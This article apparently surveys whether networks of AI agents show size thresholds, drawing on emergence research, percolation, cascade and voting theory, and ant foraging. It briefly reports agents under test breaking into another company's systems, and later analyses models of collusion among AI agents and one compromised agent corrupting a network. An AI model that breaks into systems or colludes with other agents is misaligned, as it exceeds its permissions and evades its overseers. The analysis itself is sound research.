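# Do groups of linked AI agents gain new capabilities above a certain size?

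## What would count as a capability threshold in a group of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads an instruction, chooses an action (such as a web search, a command or a message), reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the job or reaches a limit. Each agent works from its own context, which is the text available to it at that moment, and many agents also keep a memory that lasts from one job to the next. Companies increasingly run agents in groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, list finance, defence, energy, social media and personal assistance among the fields that already use them. Nobody has settled whether such a group changes in kind, and not only in degree, above a certain size.

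Two agents are linked when one can affect what the other does. The link may be direct, as when one agent sends the other a message, or it may run through shared memory, such as a file, database or message board where one agent writes and others read. Group size (N) is the number of agents that can influence one another by either route. If a thousand copies of a model each answer a different customer and have no channel between them, each copy is a separate group with N = 1.

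Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Agents may form a chain, a star around one coordinator, or a web in which everyone can reach everyone. The choice matters more as a group grows. A full web of ten agents has 45 links and a full web of a hundred has 4,950, while a star of a hundred has only 99.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as a set of agents, a graph of permitted channels, and a protocol that fixes which agent starts, which goes next and when the work stops. Group size is a property of the set of agents only, but in practice adding ninety agents to a group of ten also changes the graph and the protocol, because the new agents need channels and turns. This is one reason claims about size are hard to test.

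### The hypothesis and where it comes from

Andrea Baronchelli's essay *AI: the swarm is here* (August 2026) gives the clearest current statement of the idea. Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, and senior author on the Flint study, published it after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He suggests that at certain sizes a group of agents may acquire "new organisational capacities", and he names stable specialisation, shared conventions, collective memory, internal monitoring and the ability to reorganise after a disruption. In his examples, ten agents may only duplicate one another's work, while an eleventh makes a useful division of labour possible. A hundred may bring enough variety to explore a problem better, or enough traffic to overload their shared channels. A thousand may need roles, hierarchies,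 reputations, or rules about which information to trust. He offers these numbers as illustrations, without measurements to support them.

He also expects the effect of size to depend on topology, how varied the agents are, communication overhead, how long memory lasts and the task. That is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If no threshold appears at a hundred agents, a defender can reply that a different topology or a harder task would have produced one. A testable version has to specify the kind of group, the task, the quantity that should jump and the approximate group size at which it should do so. Baronchelli asks for something close to this when he writes that "we need scaling laws for collectives, not only models". A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small systems, that forecasts how larger ones will perform.

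Baronchelli takes the underlying idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different." Anderson agreed that everything obeys the laws of elementary particles, but he rejected the common inference that one could in principle start from those laws and work out everything else. He argued that large aggregates have properties that require their own concepts and research.

One of Anderson's examples is the rate at which molecules invert, or turn themselves inside out. Ammonia, a pyramid of four atoms, inverts about thirty billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy inverts at a tenth of that rate, and a still heavier one inverts too slowly to measure. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never inverts, so it keeps its left- or right-handed form. The rate falls until the molecule is, for practical purposes, a new kind of object, but no particular size marks the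 change. In Anderson's account, changes are mathematically sharp only in the limit where the number of particles grows without bound. "More is different" therefore does not predict that a group of agents will have a threshold at a definite size.

### Shapes of growth

Suppose an experimenter runs one task with groups of many sizes and plots the results. The quantity she varies, the group size N, is the control parameter. The group-level quantity she measures, such as the share of agents that agree or the share of jobs completed, is the order parameter.

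The curve might be steady, with each further agent adding about as much as the last, as when agents work through separate piles of documents. It might saturate, with each agent adding less than the one before. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups built from copies of one model showed this saturation and often did worse than a single agent told to reason step by step. The curve might also show a crossover, which is a fast but smooth change from one regime to another. It would then change little over a long range of group sizes, a lot over a shorter range, and little again after that.

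A phase transition can look just like a crossover in any one experiment, but only a phase transition becomes arbitrarily sharp as the system grows without limit. Group size, N, is therefore an awkward control parameter for a phase transition, because an experimenter cannot both vary N to find the transition and take N to infinity unless something else, such as the size of the task, grows with it. Calvert, Richa and Randall (2025), in *How many more is different?*, point out that phase transitions in the strict sense cannot occur in finite systems, and that the control parameter in physics is usually the strength of the interactions between the parts rather than the number of parts. In percolation, for example, a network joins up abruptly as its members gain links.

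Finite groups can still have thresholds in their number of members. Calvert and colleagues note that, at a fixed temperature below freezing, a cluster of water molecules needs roughly 90 members to sustain ice. Their definition of a critical number for finite groups uses a number x that describes the state of a group of n members, such as how many hold a certain opinion. An observer watches the group for a long time and records how often each value of x occurs. Peaks in this record are the states in which the group tends to settle, and n is critical if a peak appears or disappears at that size. In the models they examine, critical numbers commonly arise when two feedbacks compete and grow at different rates as members join, for instance when members recruit one another but also change their minds at random. An experiment on real groups of agents could directly establish at most a critical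 size in this sense, and claiming a phase transition always requires extrapolation.

### Behaviour and capability

The choice of order parameter determines whether a threshold concerns capability or only behaviour. In experiments by Flint and colleagues, agents met in pairs and scored a point when both picked the same word, and larger groups settled more reliably on one particular word. This result shows a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a larger group can do anything that a smaller one cannot. The researchers themselves distinguish their work from studies of task completion.

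A collective capability is something a group can achieve that its members could not achieve working separately on the same budget. Not everything on Baronchelli's list meets this definition. Shared conventions are behaviour, while specialisation and collective memory are ways of organising work that may or may not improve the results. If some agents drift into writing code and others into testing it, the group has a new structure, but it has a new capability only if it delivers programs that the same number of unspecialised agents could not. Crossing a behavioural threshold can even reduce capability, since a group that agrees more reliably will also agree more reliably on a wrong answer.

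### The earlier dispute over single models

Researchers had much the same argument about single models a few years ago, but over the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) instead of the number of agents. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They traced the idea to Anderson and used the term "phase transition". Arithmetic was a leading example. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite another early study in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

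Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady progress. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps in their results, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed the weakness into a general account. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and all L tokens in an answer must be right, its score is roughly p to the power L. If p rises gradually from 0.5 to 0.9, the score on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 59%. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, which they are not, but its curves resembled the published ones.

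"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family were rescored by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth slopes. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. The paper also made abilities appear suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported such jumps, by using a harsh enough score.

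The replies seriously weakened the strong form of this conclusion. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two multiple-choice tests by the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the tipping point did not move. In support of the conclusion, Sun and Wang, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, compared thousands of models on twelve tests and found no sharp jump on any of them.

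Later work suggests that chance affects which models gain an ability. Berti and colleagues also report that Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting values. Near the critical size, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had failed, and the odds of success rose smoothly with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) covers models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten starting points each. It reports that abilities appeared abruptly during training when a model learned the attention patterns (which earlier words it draws on) that the task needed. So only some jumps come from the scoring, and a curve with one model per size cannot show which.

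### A stricter test

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that both camps were debating the wrong question. In complexity science, they say, emergence means that a system's parts have organised themselves so that a shorter description of the whole is enough to predict its behaviour. Engineers, for example, can predict the flow of water from pressure and mass without following individual molecules. A jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A computer program that works only once its last loop is written also improves suddenly, but nobody would call the result emergent.

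They give five conditions, at least some of which should hold. The first is that adding parts produces a new organisation that can be described more simply. The second is that a rapid change in a control variable does the same. The third is that the system uses its own compressed internal representations. The fourth is that it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities. The fifth is that what it acquires on one task carries over to different ones. They also set a higher bar for trained or engineered systems than for molecules, because a designer may have put the structure there.

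The test transfers well to agents. If a developer writes a rule that any group of fifty or more must appoint managers, the change at fifty shows only that the rule works. It would be stronger evidence of a threshold if roles appeared without instruction above some size, and if an observer could predict the group's output from the mix of roles without reading any agent's context. This test may be too strict for a company or a regulator, though, because a jump that a designer built in, or that comes from the nature of the job, has the same consequences as one that meets all five conditions.

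### A job with ten parts

Suppose a job has ten parts, all of them required. Each agent tries every part and solves any given one with probability 0.01, independently of the other agents. All N agents miss a given part with probability 0.99^N, so at least one of them solves it with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The chance that the group solves all ten parts is (1 − 0.99^N)^10.

| Agents (N) | Parts solved on average, out of ten | Chance of all ten |
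|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 50 | 3.9 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1% |
| 200 | 8.7 | 24% |
| 300 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 500 | 9.9 | 94% |

In the right-hand column, groups of a hundred almost never succeed and groups of five hundred nearly always do. The middle column describes the same runs, but its values rise fastest at the start and then level off, with no jump. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same argument about language models, with parameters in place of agents and tokens in place of parts.

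The agents never interact, so the group does not reorganise at any size. An engineer who had only run groups of fifty could count the parts solved, work out that each agent has about a 1% chance at each part, and forecast the whole table. The group also has no collective capability, because one agent that makes 300 passes at the job and keeps whatever it solves has the same 60% chance of finishing as a group of 300. The steep rise comes from the amount of work done, and dividing that work among many agents only makes it faster.

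The chance of success rises in a gradual crossover, from 10% at about 157 agents to 90% at about 454. Adding more agents would not make this rise any sharper, but enlarging the job would. With a thousand equally hard parts, the chance rises from 10% at about 600 agents to 90% at about 910, which is a proportionally narrower range, and it narrows further as parts are added. Even a perfectly sharp threshold, in the limit of many parts, would not require communication between agents.

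The jump in the right-hand column between 100 and 500 agents is real, and it matters to anyone who depends on the whole job. A program with nine of its ten modules may not run, and a break-in that takes ten steps fails after nine. The scoring objection shows that we can't infer some new organisation inside the group from the jump alone. It doesn't change the consequences of the jump, but it makes them easier to foresee if somebody counts the parts of the job.

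These assumptions favour large groups. If one of the ten parts is ten times harder than the rest, the chance of success with 500 agents falls from 94% to 37%. If the underlying model cannot solve one part, adding copies will not help. Something must also recognise correct solutions and assemble them, and the calculation leaves out this work.

If the agents are linked by a shared board on which they tick off solved parts, so that nobody works on those again, the group needs about 1,000 attempts at single parts, on average, to finish. The 300 agents that cannot see one another's results make 3,000 attempts and still fail 40% of the time. But a single agent with a notebook would also need only about 1,000 attempts, so the saving comes from the memory and not from the number of agents.

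### What a demonstration needs

Most published studies could not have found a threshold even if there was one. Flint and colleagues note that the vast majority compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size. Two data points fit all four shapes of growth equally well. In Shamim Quadir's account of the study for City St George's, Baronchelli says "you have to sweep the range", and that no single number marks the change because it depends on the model and on what the group is deciding. Each size also needs many runs, as Zhao's experiments with duplicate models showed. An average score of 50% may mean that every group finished half the job or that half the groups finished all of it, and only the second pattern suggests two distinct regimes.

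A test for a capability threshold has to keep the model, prompts, tools and each agent's budget the same across group sizes, which is difficult. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that experiments show group size often works through other factors, such as how well members can observe and monitor one another, or whether enough of them have joined in for the rest to follow. Language models may also respond differently to the same social fact when it is presented as a count, a percentage or a story about a named individual. An agent that reads "700 others agree" has received a different prompt from one that reads "7 others agree", even if the share is identical. To attribute an effect to group size, an experimenter has to vary the links per agent and the wording separately.

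The baseline in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) depends on the task. When contributions simply add up, the baseline is a set of independent agents that split the same total token budget as the group. When the task calls for one coherent product, such as a plan or a program, the baseline is a single agent that can use the whole budget to think for longer. Keeping the budgets equal separates gains due to interaction from gains due to using more tokens.

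Li shows why a group should be compared with a single agent. If the group's members can speak in sequence, share their whole history and run on the same model, one agent can in principle play all the roles. On three standard tests, with groups of three or four roles, the single agent's accuracy was between 2 points below and 4 points above the group's, and it used about half the tokens. One agent cannot replace a group in this way if the members sample independently, hold private information or run on different models, so collective capabilities are more likely to be found in such groups.

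A group's lead over a single agent can also jump because the single agent got worse. Li gave one agent a growing library of skills to choose from, ranging from 5 to 200. The agent chose well up to a certain library size and much worse beyond it, especially when the skills were similar. An experimenter who plotted only a group's lead over such an agent might see it jump at some size and wrongly credit the group. Plotting separate curves for the group and the single agent would show which one had changed.

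Finally, the measure must not create the jump. Applying a cut-off to a smoothly rising score will create one, and averaging easy and hard tasks together can too, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for single models. Researchers can address the first problem by reporting how many parts of a job the group solved as well as how many jobs it completed, and the second by reporting results by task difficulty. The same work treats intervention as the best evidence of a mechanism, which means disabling the suspected cause and checking whether the ability disappears. This is unusually easy with agents. An experimenter can take a group above its supposed threshold, cut the links or wipe the shared memory, and rerun the task with the same agents and budget. If the group still succeeds, the links or memory removed were not what took it past the threshold.

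## Theory: when networks change abruptly

Cutting the links between agents is a useful test because network science predicts a threshold in the number of links. The oldest result is for random networks. In *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi (1960) took a fixed set of points, added links one at a time between random pairs, and worked out what the network would typically look like at each stage. For a long time the network consists of small, separate pieces. Then, after relatively few more links, one connected piece contains a large share of the points.

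### Percolation

Call a set of agents a cluster if each can reach every other along some chain of links, and let c be the mean number of links per agent. While c is below 1, every cluster is tiny, and the largest grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Once c passes 1, a single cluster holds a fixed share of the whole network, however large the network is, and the remaining agents sit in tiny clusters. This change is percolation. (Erdős and Rényi put the threshold at ½ because they counted links per point, and each link has two ends.)

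A search that starts from one agent and follows links outward shows why the threshold is 1. Each newly reached agent leads, on average, to c more. If c is below 1, each round finds fewer new agents than the last, and the search soon dies out. If c is above 1, the search can keep growing until it mostly reaches agents it has already found.

The size of the large cluster follows from a short argument. Let S be its share of all agents. An agent is outside the cluster only if none of its neighbours is inside. It has cS neighbours inside on average, and with random links the chance of having none is exp(−cS). So 1 − S = exp(−cS), which gives

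S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. When c exceeds 1 there is also a positive solution, which is 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2. Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, recounts that Francis Galton and Henry Watson met the same mathematics in the 1870s while studying how surnames die out. They noticed only the zero solution and wrongly concluded that every surname must eventually disappear. (The consensus equation m = tanh(βm), for agents that respond to the average opinion of their group, gains extra solutions in the same way when β passes 1.)

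Spencer also describes a computer run on a million points. With 400,000 links (c = 0.8), the largest cluster had 168 points. With 600,000 links (c = 1.2), it had 309,433, close to the equation's prediction of about 314,000. The cluster's share of the points rises from zero at the threshold, steeply but without a jump. Just above c = 1, it is roughly 2(c − 1).

### From links to group size

Erdős and Rényi held the number of points fixed and varied the number of links. Applying their result to a growing number of agents requires an assumption about how the links change as agents join. The table compares two possibilities. In one, every pair of agents has a 0.001 chance of a link, so c is about N/1,000. In the other, agents average three links each, however many agents there are. N counts all agents present, whether or not they can reach one another.

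| Agents (N) | Links per agent, at 0.001 per pair | Share in the large cluster, at 0.001 per pair | Share in the large cluster, at three links per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | none | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | none | 94% |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | 18% | 94% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 58% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 80% | 94% |
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 94% | 94% |

If each pair of agents has a fixed 0.001 chance of being linked, there is a threshold near 1,000 agents. If the chance were 0.01, the threshold would be near 100. If each agent instead has a fixed number of links, adding agents produces no threshold. The number of agents matters only through its effect on how connected the network is, so a critical number depends as much on the wiring as on the agents. *Life Finds A Way* (2025) shows the same dependence in a simulation of cooperating agents, where raising the maximum probability of a link lowered the population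 at which the network joined up.

Connecting every agent takes many more links. Erdős and Rényi showed that the last unconnected agents join the network only when the average number of links per agent reaches about the natural logarithm of N. If each pair has a 0.001 chance of being linked, that happens at around 9,100 agents. The critical number is therefore higher for a message that must reach every agent than for one that must reach most of them.

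Neither wiring rule describes AI agents very well. If every pair has the same fixed chance of being linked, the number of links per agent grows in proportion to N, and many real networks are much sparser than that, according to the EPFL lecture notes *Random Graphs*. An agent with a limited context also cannot read messages from an ever-larger number of others. Developers rarely wire agents at random either. They can connect all the agents from the start through a coordinator or a shared message board, and then there is no threshold at which the group becomes connected. Such a threshold is more plausible where agents with different owners meet by chance, as on an open marketplace.

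Percolation also concerns reach and is not a direct measure of capability. When it happens, many small groups become one large group, and what one agent knows can reach more than a thousand others. Whether the agents achieve more with that information depends on the task.

### Cascades and the upper limit on links

In percolation, extra links can only help something spread, but they can also hinder it if agents need more than one contact to persuade them. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied agents that are either off or on. An agent switches on when at least a set fraction of its neighbours are on, and then stays on. Watts meant the model to cover fads, new technologies and power failures. Models of supply chains and banks use related rules.

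Suppose each agent switches on when at least 18% of its neighbours are on. If one random agent switches on, a neighbour with five links now has 20% of its neighbours on and switches too, but a neighbour with six links has only 17% on and does not. Watts calls an agent "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can switch it on, which here means any agent with five links or fewer. A small shock can spread across a large network only if the vulnerable agents form a large connected cluster, so this is again a percolation problem, restricted to those agents.

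Watts's condition for a global cascade, one that takes over a fixed share of even an infinite network, is

Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) p(k) > c,

where p(k) is the share of agents with k links and ρ(k) is the chance that an agent with k links is vulnerable. Dividing both sides by c makes the meaning clearer. Follow a random link to the agent at its far end. If that agent is vulnerable, it passes the change on along its other k − 1 links. The cascade can grow if this gives more than one onward link on average.

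Adding links raises k − 1 but lowers ρ(k), because an agent with many neighbours is influenced less by any one of them, so connectivity has both a lower and an upper limit for cascades. With the 18% rule on a random network, the average number of onward links is just under 1 at c = 1, 1.9 at c = 3 and 0.34 at c = 8. The condition holds between about 1.02 and 5.8 links per agent, which is the cascade window. Below this window the network is too fragmented for a cascade to spread, and above it too few agents are vulnerable.

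If every pair again has a 0.001 chance of a link, a growing population would become prone to cascades from a single agent at about 1,000 agents and resistant to them above about 5,800. These limits may not apply to larger initial shocks, because several agents switching together can make a well-connected neighbour switch when one agent could not.

Cascades also behave differently at the two ends of the window. Near the lower limit, they come in all sizes. Near the upper limit, almost every shock dies out, but a rare one reaches the vulnerable cluster and switches enough agents that even the stubborn ones follow. In a network of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 links each, Watts saw one global cascade in 1,000 trials. At that rate, a tester who tried 300 shocks would have about a 74% chance of seeing no global cascade and might reasonably call the system stable.

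Variety among agents has mixed effects in this model. When Watts let the switching fraction differ between agents but kept the average the same, cascades became possible over a wider range of networks, so a population of identical agents would be safer in this one respect. Unequal numbers of links made networks more resistant to random shocks, but the best-connected agents became unusually effective at starting cascades.

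*Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (Vazquez, 2026) describes a different upper limit. Its agents divide their time between private tasks and joint ones, and a joint task happens only if everyone involved chooses it at the same moment. An agent stops offering to do joint tasks if its partners keep failing to turn up. Each extra partner divides an agent's attention further, and beyond a critical number of partners, joint work collapses. This number is lower when tasks need more participants, which implies a maximum group size. The model was built for human schedules, but AI agents with limited budgets and many collaborators could face the same problem.

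### Majority votes

Agents can also pool their judgements without a network between them. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers the simplest case, a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability p, above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, with a probability that approaches 1.

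With p = 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. Accuracy rises smoothly with group size, without a threshold. If p is below one half, the majority in a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Grofman, Owen and Feld set this out formally in *Thirteen theorems in search of the truth*.

The number of votes can also mislead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of the cases where they split 8 to 6. Under the theorem's assumptions, once the votes are counted, only the margin affects how likely the majority is to be right. A 501 to 499 split among such advisers would deserve no more confidence than two advisers who agree.

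The independence assumption usually fails. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of looking at a problem. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the conclusion that huge groups are infallible "untenable". Copies of one language model have far more in common than the members of most juries do.

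Let ρ now stand for the correlation between whether any two agents are right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula in which N correlated voters count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten agents count as 3.6, a hundred count as 4.8, and no number of agents counts as more than 5. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same calculation to the vote share, whose variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero as more agents vote.

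Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how correlated real models are. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models approving or rejecting factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between hidden scores behind the yes-or-no votes rather than between the votes themselves, so it can't go into the formula above. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. For repeated answers from the same model the median was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such answers brought almost no improvement.

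In Li and Hai's model, a majority vote among infinitely many agents is still wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between agents, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If agents are right 80% of the time and their correlation is 0.6, the vote is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. For most of the correlations Li and Hai measured between model families, the vote would still have 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate. These figures assume identical agents and equal correlations, so a panel of varied models may do better or worse.

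*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* explains that as more answers from a single model are put to a vote, accuracy approaches a ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 20% of the time on the other three. It would average 69% with one answer per question and 70% with a million votes per question. Voting helps more when the wrong answers differ from one another, as they often do on open-ended problems, because the right answer can then win with less than half the votes.

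None of this gives majority voting a threshold in N. Correlation only makes the curve level off earlier. Agents that exchange their reasoning can exceed the ceiling if they can recognise a correct argument, since it may then be enough for one agent to find it. But the argument has to reach the others, so the pattern of links matters again.

### What finite groups show instead

Condorcet's voting model does have a phase transition, but its control parameter is each voter's accuracy, p. The table shows the chance that the majority is right for values of p just below and just above one half.

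| Independent voters | p = 0.45 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 50% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |

As the number of voters grows, the chance of a correct majority rises more steeply around p = one half. With infinitely many voters, it would jump from zero to one at that point. For any finite number of voters, though, it is a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps or corners. The expected size of the largest cluster in a finite random network is also a polynomial, in the chance of a link. This is why a strict phase transition needs an infinite system.

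In a random network of n agents, the change is a gradual crossover over a range of c around 1, with a width proportional to n^(−1/3). Spencer's calculations suggest that the range extends about 4n^(−1/3) on either side of 1. For a million agents, the change then takes place between c = 0.96 and c = 1.04. For a thousand, it takes place between 0.6 and 1.4, and for a hundred it covers most of the range from 0 to 2. In the earlier example with a 0.001 chance per pair, the threshold "near 1,000" is therefore a gradual change between about 600 and 1,400 agents.

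Chance matters a great deal inside this range. Spencer followed the ten largest clusters in a network of 100,000 points. When the network had some 52,000 links, the two largest clusters had about 2,500 and 1,850 points. After roughly 1,100 more links, the five largest had merged and the biggest cluster had about 9,100 points. In another run, the mergers would have happened at slightly different moments.

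Even a very small system can have two distinct regimes. Vazquez ran a pair of agents 140 times with identical settings. The agents worked together most of the time in 93 runs, hardly at all by the end in 45, and somewhere in between in only two. These results form two peaks of the kind that Calvert and colleagues look for, but a model of a single pair cannot show whether either peak depends on group size.

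Simulations of finite systems can also mislead about whether a transition is abrupt. In 2009 Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer studied a modified random network. At each step they drew two possible links at random and added the one whose ends lay in smaller clusters, measured by the product of the two cluster sizes. This rule slows the growth of large clusters. Their simulations suggested that a giant cluster eventually formed in a real jump, and they called this numerical evidence "conclusive". In a network of a million points, the largest cluster would grow from at most 1,000 points to at least 500,000 within 20,000 added links.

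It was wrong about the limit of infinite network size. In *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, Riordan and Warnke (2011) proved that the largest cluster grows without a jump under this rule and every similar one. A jump would need a large stock of medium-sized clusters ready to merge. They showed that such stocks would have to build up at every scale and partly survive until the critical point, and the network does not have enough points to fill them all. The review *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) adds that under some related rules the largest cluster grows in steps arbitrarily close to the critical point, but continuously at the point itself. For anyone who runs a network of a million machines, growth in the largest cluster from 0.1% to 50% of the machines after 2% more links is still a jump for practical purposes.

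The episode is a reason for caution about *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026), which reports a "textbook discontinuous phase transition" from simulations. The simulated players decided whether to contribute to a common pot. When they interacted in groups of three and decided by majority, cooperation rose abruptly at a critical mass of about 10%. In groups of five, the critical mass was about 15%. Networks of pairs did not show this abrupt rise. Links between several agents at once could plausibly make a change steeper, but its sharpness in the limit is an extrapolation. The paper also predicts that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would need a critical mass above 30%, and compares this with a reply rate of 6.5%. A reply rate probably does not measure the same thing.

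### Jenkins's thresholds for collusion

Jenkins's *Critical Mass*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR listed in 2026, applies this kind of theory directly to AI agents. It derives thresholds in the number of agents, the density of the network (the share of possible links that exist) and the bandwidth of communication. Jenkins argues that collusion, by which he means coordinated malicious activity among agents, becomes self-sustaining beyond these thresholds. He describes the transition as sharp and analogous to percolation on random graphs. A second model treats corruption as an infection that spreads through networks of trust, and gives conditions under which one compromised agent brings down the whole system.

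Much of this follows from the analogy. In a random network, the number of agents and the density matter only through their product, the average number of links per agent, c. Bandwidth could enter in the same way. If a link carries a usable message with probability b, the threshold is b × c = 1. When each pair of agents has a 0.001 chance of being linked, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 doubles the critical number of agents from 1,000 to 2,000. If agents average three links each regardless of how many agents there are, there is no critical number, and collusion can spread in a population of any size as long as b is above one third. In this simple model, Jenkins's three thresholds are a single threshold on b × c, so a rule that capped the number of agents and ignored their links could easily fail to keep a network below it.

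The analogy also assumes that contact with one other agent can be enough to make an agent join in, as in percolation and simple models of infection. If AI agents join a scheme only when about a fifth of the agents they deal with have already joined, Watts's model applies instead. Above that model's upper limit, a denser network makes it harder for one bad agent to start anything, whereas Jenkins's thresholds imply the opposite. Copies of a model that share a flaw might also act together on the same cue without exchanging messages, and keeping the number of links below a threshold would not prevent that.

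Jenkins checked his predictions in simulations with mixed populations, several network topologies and different agent architectures, but his abstract reports no experiment on real language models. If simulated agents follow the rule that the theory assumes, a simulation can confirm the mathematics and show that it holds despite some variety among the agents, but not that language models follow the rule. For now, it is a conjecture that the thresholds apply to AI agents.

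Theoretical predictions can be checked on real models. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel et al., 2026) derived trade-offs between the number of agents and their bandwidth on reasoning problems, then found the predicted trade-offs in pretrained language models on artificial tasks. Someone could test Jenkins's theory by running real agents at several population sizes and densities. If percolation governs collusion, the results should fall close to a single curve when plotted against usable links per agent, and larger populations should only make that curve steeper.

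## Evidence from ant colonies and human groups

Biologists have run the kind of test on ants that Jenkins's theory still lacks for agents. Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks (2001), in *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants*, varied colony size and counted how many workers reached a food source. Their colonies are probably the clearest case of a group gaining an ability by adding members.

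### Pharaoh's ants

A Pharaoh's ant that finds food marks the route with pheromone, a scent that other ants can follow and strengthen. The scent evaporates, and an ant is more likely to lose a faint trail than a strong one. In a small colony, the trail can vanish before another ant finds it.

*Phase Transitions in Insect Populations* (Myers, 2006) describes the experiment, in which a feeder of sugar solution stood 50 cm from the nest. In colonies of fewer than about 600 ants, the number of ants at the feeder did not rise, so they could find the feeder only by chance. In larger colonies the number did rise, although some of these colonies failed to form a trail in a given trial.

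The researchers also wrote down a mean-field model, in which each ant responds to the average state of the colony. If n is the colony size and x the number of ants at the feeder, then

dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − sx/(s + x).

The first term counts arrivals. Each ant elsewhere finds the food by chance at rate α, or by following the trail at rate βx, which grows with the number already using it. The last term counts ants that lose the trail, which each ant does less often when the trail is busy. For illustration, let α = 0.0045, β = 0.00015 and s = 10. The number of ants at the feeder then settles at these values:

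| Colony size | Starting with no trail | Starting with a strong trail |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 2 |
| 700 | 6 | 595 |
| 1,000 | 931 | 931 |

The counts are far higher than in the experiment, partly because every ant in the model forages. The middle row matters most because it shows that a colony of between about 475 and 910 ants has two stable states, and which one it ends up in depends on its history. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, disappears if the food is easy to find. With α raised to 0.021, the number at the feeder rises quickly but without a jump, from 20 to 200 as the colony grows from about 300 to 390 ants.

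Beekman and colleagues tested for hysteresis in real ants by giving colonies of 300 and 700 a head start. They left the feeder beside the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moved it back to 50 cm. The colonies of 300 still showed no significant increase. In the colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 with the head start and 2.6 without it, with a spread of 3.3 around each average. The researchers called this a first-order phase transition, meaning an abrupt one. Two colony sizes and a difference of two ants are weak evidence for that label. The result fits better with a critical size as Calvert and colleagues define it for finite groups, the size at which a second stable state appears.

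Trail formation comes close to a collective capability. A colony of 700 ants can form a trail, but the same ants split into two colonies of 350 probably would not. The experiment counted ants at the feeder, though, and did not measure food collected per worker.

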